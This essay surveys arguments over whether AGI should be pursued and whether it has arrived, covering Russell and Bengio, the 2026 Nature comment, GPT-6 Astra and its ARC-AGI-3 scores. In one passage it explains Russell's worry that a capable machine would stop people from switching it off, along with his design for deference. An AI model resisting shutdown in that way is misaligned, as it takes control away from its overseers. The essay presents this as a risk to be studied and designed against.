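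Modern machine learning depends on many such settings, called hyperparameters. Before training a network, for example, an engineer chooses how many layers it has and how much to change it after each mistake. Kriuk measures progress by the share of these decisions that a system makes for itself:

A(S) = (1 / |H|) × Σ w(h) × α(h), added up over every setting h in the set H

Here |H| is the number of settings, α(h) runs from 0 (a person chooses the setting) to 1 (the system does), and w(h) is the setting's importance, with the weights averaging 1. A system with four equally important settings would score (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375, if it chose one by itself, shared the choice of a second equally with its engineers, and left the other two to them.

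His argument for waiting has three steps. Most of the unsolved problems on the way to AGI, such as coping with unfamiliar situations and learning new things without forgetting old ones, are problems of adaptation. Researchers can measure progress on adaptation, but they can't agree on how to measure progress toward AGI. Anyone who aims directly at AGI must therefore either solve these problems along the way, which would be faster if they named them, or bet that larger models will make solving them unnecessary.

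The second step has two problems. Kriuk acknowledges that the index depends on which settings one lists, so an engineer could raise a score by dividing an automatic setting into several smaller ones. His definition of narrowness is also too broad. He calls a system narrow if a person outside it has to make any change in its behaviour that a new situation requires, so he classes language models as narrow because users have to prompt them. But an employee who needs a manager to explain a new procedure also relies on someone else to change, and nobody would call the employee a narrow intelligence for that reason.

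In 2006, Wang and Goertzel were already responding to the objection that it was too early to work on AGI, which was much more plausible then. By 2026, systems designed for breadth were learning unfamiliar games and completing long software projects. Kriuk may be right that adaptation is the next problem to solve, but companies pursuing AGI are working on it too.

### The fear of success

Russell bases his objection on the possibility that AI research might achieve its goal. Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and people are bad at stating everything they care about. A weak machine with a flawed objective does limited damage, but a very capable one could pursue that objective in ways nobody foresaw. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve its objective once off. If the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right that any level of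 intelligence is compatible with any goal, greater intelligence would not correct the objective.

Russell wants to change the design of machines so that they are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to defer to people. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw away some old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that this would please the owner, a gain of 10 points, and a 20% chance that the papers are precious, a loss of 20 points.

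- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.
- If it lets the owner stop it, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

The robot does better by leaving the owner in control. If it were certain that the papers were rubbish, it would gain nothing by asking. The example assumes that the owner knows what is in the papers and that the robot's doubts are realistic. Both assumptions get harder to satisfy when a machine's plans are too complicated for people to follow.

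Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, began writing about "rogue AI" in 2023. In 2025 he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Russell would still build a general machine but change how it treats its objective, whereas Bengio wants a system that has much of the same knowledge but does not act independently. Both oppose building the highly autonomous systems that OpenAI's charter calls AGI unless someone first finds a way to control them.

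A person can believe that AGI is dangerous without opposing it. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Dario Amodei, who all lead efforts to build very powerful AI. One way to reconcile these positions is to argue that somebody will build AGI anyway, so the more careful developers should get there first. *Against racing to AGI* identifies the assumptions this argument needs: another party is really racing, the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and, if the case is a moral one, the world would be much better off with this winner than with another. A country that races without checking the first assumption may cause another country to start racing.

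Other replies deny that the danger is so great. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts about the leading arguments for extinction by AI would also weaken the case for putting that risk ahead of poverty, global health and climate change. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind such warnings, which have reached European policymakers partly through Bengio. Wang thinks that many fears about AGI rest on misconceptions, and that researchers should speed up because they can solve the remaining safety problems only by working on AGI. This would be persuasive if understanding reliably kept pace with capability, but if it doesn't, working faster leaves less time to solve those problems.

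*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises a more unusual worry, that even an AGI with the right objectives would be a risk. It argues that human intelligence is so recent in evolutionary terms that nobody knows whether it helps a species survive in the long run, and that AGI might inherit whatever is wrong with it. The uncertainty is real, but it comes from a single species and is weak evidence about machines, which people design for their own purposes and which don't have to survive natural selection.

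### Opponents who disagree about the facts

Hanna and Bender oppose the pursuit of AGI because they think it is a myth that diverts money and attention, while Bengio opposes it because he thinks it could succeed. They can't both be right about the technology. If AGI is a myth, warnings about it advertise the companies' products and distract from the harm that existing systems do, but if it is close, calling it a myth encourages people to ignore it.

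The disagreement has become personal at times. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reproduces a post in which Gebru wrote that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL by writing about rogue AI and citing Bostrom. Gebru and Torres also argue that companies use talk of extinction to present themselves as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products.

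People on opposite sides of the dispute can support the same policy. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, whom Torres counts among the TESCREALists, also supports a moratorium. But if research continues, their reasons lead to different rules. A law requiring every AI product to have a defined and tested use would satisfy much of Gebru and Torres's case, but a company could still train a dangerous system and keep it in its own laboratory. A limit on the computing power used for training would address that danger, but it wouldn't prevent a small program from screening job applicants unfairly.

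## Has AGI already been built?

Engineers have already built AGI by the less demanding definitions, and some researchers have said so since 2023. Nobody had shown by the end of November 2026 that any system met the more demanding definitions, although that autumn's systems could do much that sceptics had expected to be beyond them.

### The claim of 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that models such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of calculation. A machine can likewise be general and still make many mistakes. The models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but Agüera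 y Arcas and Norvig thought fixing every such flaw would be a different project, closer to building superintelligence.

They listed five ways in which the models were general. Four were the range of topics, tasks, languages and media (text, images and sound) that the models could handle. The fifth was "instructability", meaning that a user can describe a new task in ordinary words, or give a few examples, and the model will attempt it without further training. One of their example tasks is to produce "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". The engineers of a narrow system, by contrast, choose its tasks in advance.

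Agüera y Arcas attributes generality to language. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, however, brain damage can destroy the ability to use words but leave the ability to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. He may be right about that, but the many things a person learns by doing are hard to put into words, and in 2023 he and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can pose in ordinary language and score, which excludes most of a plumber's work.

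They also divided their critics into two groups. Some critics require a system to have a particular design, whatever it can do, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that passing a good test should be enough. Others predict that a certain design will not work, and a system of that design would prove them wrong by passing the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom they cited, made both kinds of objection, arguing that language models did not understand what they were saying and that a robust system would need a way to manipulate symbols.

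Marcus (2023) answered them within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, comparing the essay to older false alarms, such as Marvin Minsky's supposed belief in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. There had been another false alarm only weeks before, when Sam Altman announced, perhaps as a joke, that "AGI has been achieved internally", and withdrew the claim a few hours later.

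### The *Nature* comment of 2026

In February 2026 four academics made the case again in a comment in *Nature*: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both philosophy and data science. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California San Diego, reports that they looked for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They did not ask for perfection or for mastery of every subject, since no person has either. Nor did they require a human-like design. They then sorted the evidence into three tiers:

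1. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They didn't think the third was necessary, because hardly any human reaches it. For the first tier, they could point to a March 2025 experiment at their university. Judges in that experiment picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans.

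Philosophers discussed Chen and colleagues' comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and several thought it reached its conclusion too quickly. Daniel Story pointed out that its standard for AGI changes partway through. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics object that language models have no bodies, they call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans perform, the alien would not have AGI as the comment defines it. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Chen and colleagues could fix this by leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as many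 others do, but their conclusion would then cover less.

Will Conner objected to how Chen and colleagues treat goals. They accept that models don't form goals of their own, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thought it at least plausible that general intelligence involves forming new goals when circumstances change, and found almost no argument against this in their comment. Whether a system that only answers questions counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. It could pass every exam and still not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

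Tim Maudlin's objection would apply to any machine judged by its answers. A giant table that listed a sensible reply to every possible message would converse perfectly, but only its makers would be intelligent. No one could build such a table, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, since the example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He adds that it is fair to judge machines and people differently. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations.

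He is right that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being as large as the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. His argument also matters less for AGI than for intelligence in his sense. An employer who wants the work done has little reason to care whether the machine thinks, which is why Searle's similar argument did not affect most definitions of AGI.

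Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied at more length that high scores on known tasks are not the same as flexibility in the real world. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, though nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more telling comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was flagged in the material. This difference in ability would matter in most jobs.

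Their economic evidence is weaker. They note that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but firms can be slow to use a capable machine. They also wrongly claim that the definition of AGI had been stable for years until Chen and colleagues weakened it. The researchers who met in Bethesda in 2006 could not agree on a definition, and the formula by Legg and Hutter that the reply cites as a standard has no threshold for a system to meet.

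### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left it to readers to decide whether Astra was AGI and added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

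In September, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Until April, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel of experts and could have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI had become a marketing term that Brockman was using to OpenAI's advantage.

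Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently described AGI on a podcast as poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term". The remark was odd, given that AGI is central to OpenAI's mission and Brockman announced its arrival in about the same week.

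Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6, congratulating OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the Texas data centre, who had called the site "the birthplace of AGI". There are two reasons for caution about Huang's claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in it that February. Huang had also already announced in March that AGI had been reached, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, so Astra can't have been what persuaded him.

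Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors took little notice. Earlier on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI had published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Huang's claim and Pachocki's warning are compatible, since a system can be hard to control whether or not it counts as AGI.

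### One test, two scores

The most useful evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a system must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. A model plays the game over a long series of separate requests. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

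| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest setting, so it evidently can work out the games. Under the standard harness, it seems to have trouble choosing what to write down. It took notes in its own dense shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves, but notes help only if they contain what the player later needs.

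The relevant score depends on the question. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra fell well short of that standard. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems fairer to me than it may first look, because people keep their train of thought between moves and don't have to rebuild it from notes.

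Newspapers and websites often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison, and explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous improvement.

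ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the number people took. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison isn't biased in Astra's favor, because the baseline excludes people who never finished. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that on this measure it no longer does.

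Even so, it writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules, a definite end and no element of chance, unlike most of what people face. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

### Tests that nobody ran

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. The scores OpenAI reported were uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test for AI agents.

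Astra had no results on some of the oldest proposed tests. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Physical tests are also hard to apply, because Astra works through software and could attempt Steve Wozniak's coffee test only by controlling a robot.

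Marcus pointed Huang to the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, had chosen as a test of generality. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made them the subject of a bet in December 2024. If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks. They described four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do, which seems to follow the order of their list:

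| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write a book of Pulitzer standard; write a screenplay of Oscar standard; make a Nobel-standard discovery; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

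A system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest, while an ordinary adult would manage only four. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* therefore objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The objection is fair when the list is used to deny that AGI exists, because Marcus and Brundage offered success as evidence of generality and never said that a general system had to succeed.

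The bet also doesn't allow ten separate systems to share the work, though some tailoring is acceptable. That rule matters for judging OpenAI, because its most impressive result that September did not come from Astra.

### Disagreements about what the systems can do

Days after the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model, more capable than Astra, had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Astra formalised and checked the proof. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what another did, since a company may have several remarkable systems without having a general one.

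The result does bear on the complaint that AI lacks originality. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Earlier in the year, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors had dismissed AI's proofs of open problems, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that such proofs mostly came from searching and recombining known techniques. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

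Nobody can say that about Navier–Stokes, or about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October. Experts had worked on both for decades. Human mathematicians also build on known techniques, so anyone who calls the new proofs recombination needs to explain what a really new idea would look like. Goertzel's remark may hold for Astra, whose own contribution at launch was an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers, but it is much harder to apply to the best systems of that autumn.

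Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test of originality that these proofs would not pass. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Einstein had to work out what question to answer, while the Navier–Stokes problem was already precisely stated. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so he evidently thought that existing systems still lacked some of them.

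Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expects the gaps to be more ordinary. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He didn't name any, but his objection is easy to test because anyone can look for them. Yann LeCun, who doesn't think even people have general intelligence, would look for such gaps in the physical world, where a child learns how objects behave long before reading about them.

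### Disagreements about the word

Other objections would stand however well the models performed. Joscha Bach does not dispute what they can do. Besides complaining about how much they have to read, he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would not use vast computing power to answer a simple query. Chen and colleagues reply that efficiency is separate from intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi answered on Daily Nous that the gap between a child and a language model is too large for this comparison and suggests that the child is doing something else entirely.

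Astra's results show how the facts on both sides can be true. It needed about half as many actions as people to get through a new game, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It counts as a quick learner if its experience is measured from the start of the game and a very slow one if training is included, and testing it on more games could not show which measure is correct.

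Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, thinks the problem is measurement. She told Information Age that "economically valuable work", in OpenAI's charter, depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She concludes that, on the public evidence, Astra has not achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her premise supports the weaker conclusion that neither she nor Huang can know whether AGI has arrived.

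Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI", has tried to make it easier to apply by setting a low threshold. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. It doesn't have to match the achievements of exceptional people like Einstein. On November 25, 2026, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of reaching Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

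Legg, like Chen and colleagues, compares machines with ordinary people rather than geniuses, but Chen and colleagues think AGI has arrived, and Legg was still forecasting it nine months later. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Chen and colleagues accept a system that is strong in many domains and has some gaps, as every person does, while Legg requires the whole range of what people can typically do. The rest of the disagreement is about how many ordinary mental tasks the best systems still fail at. That is a question of fact, and comparing the systems with Walsh's eight-year-old would be a good way to start answering it.
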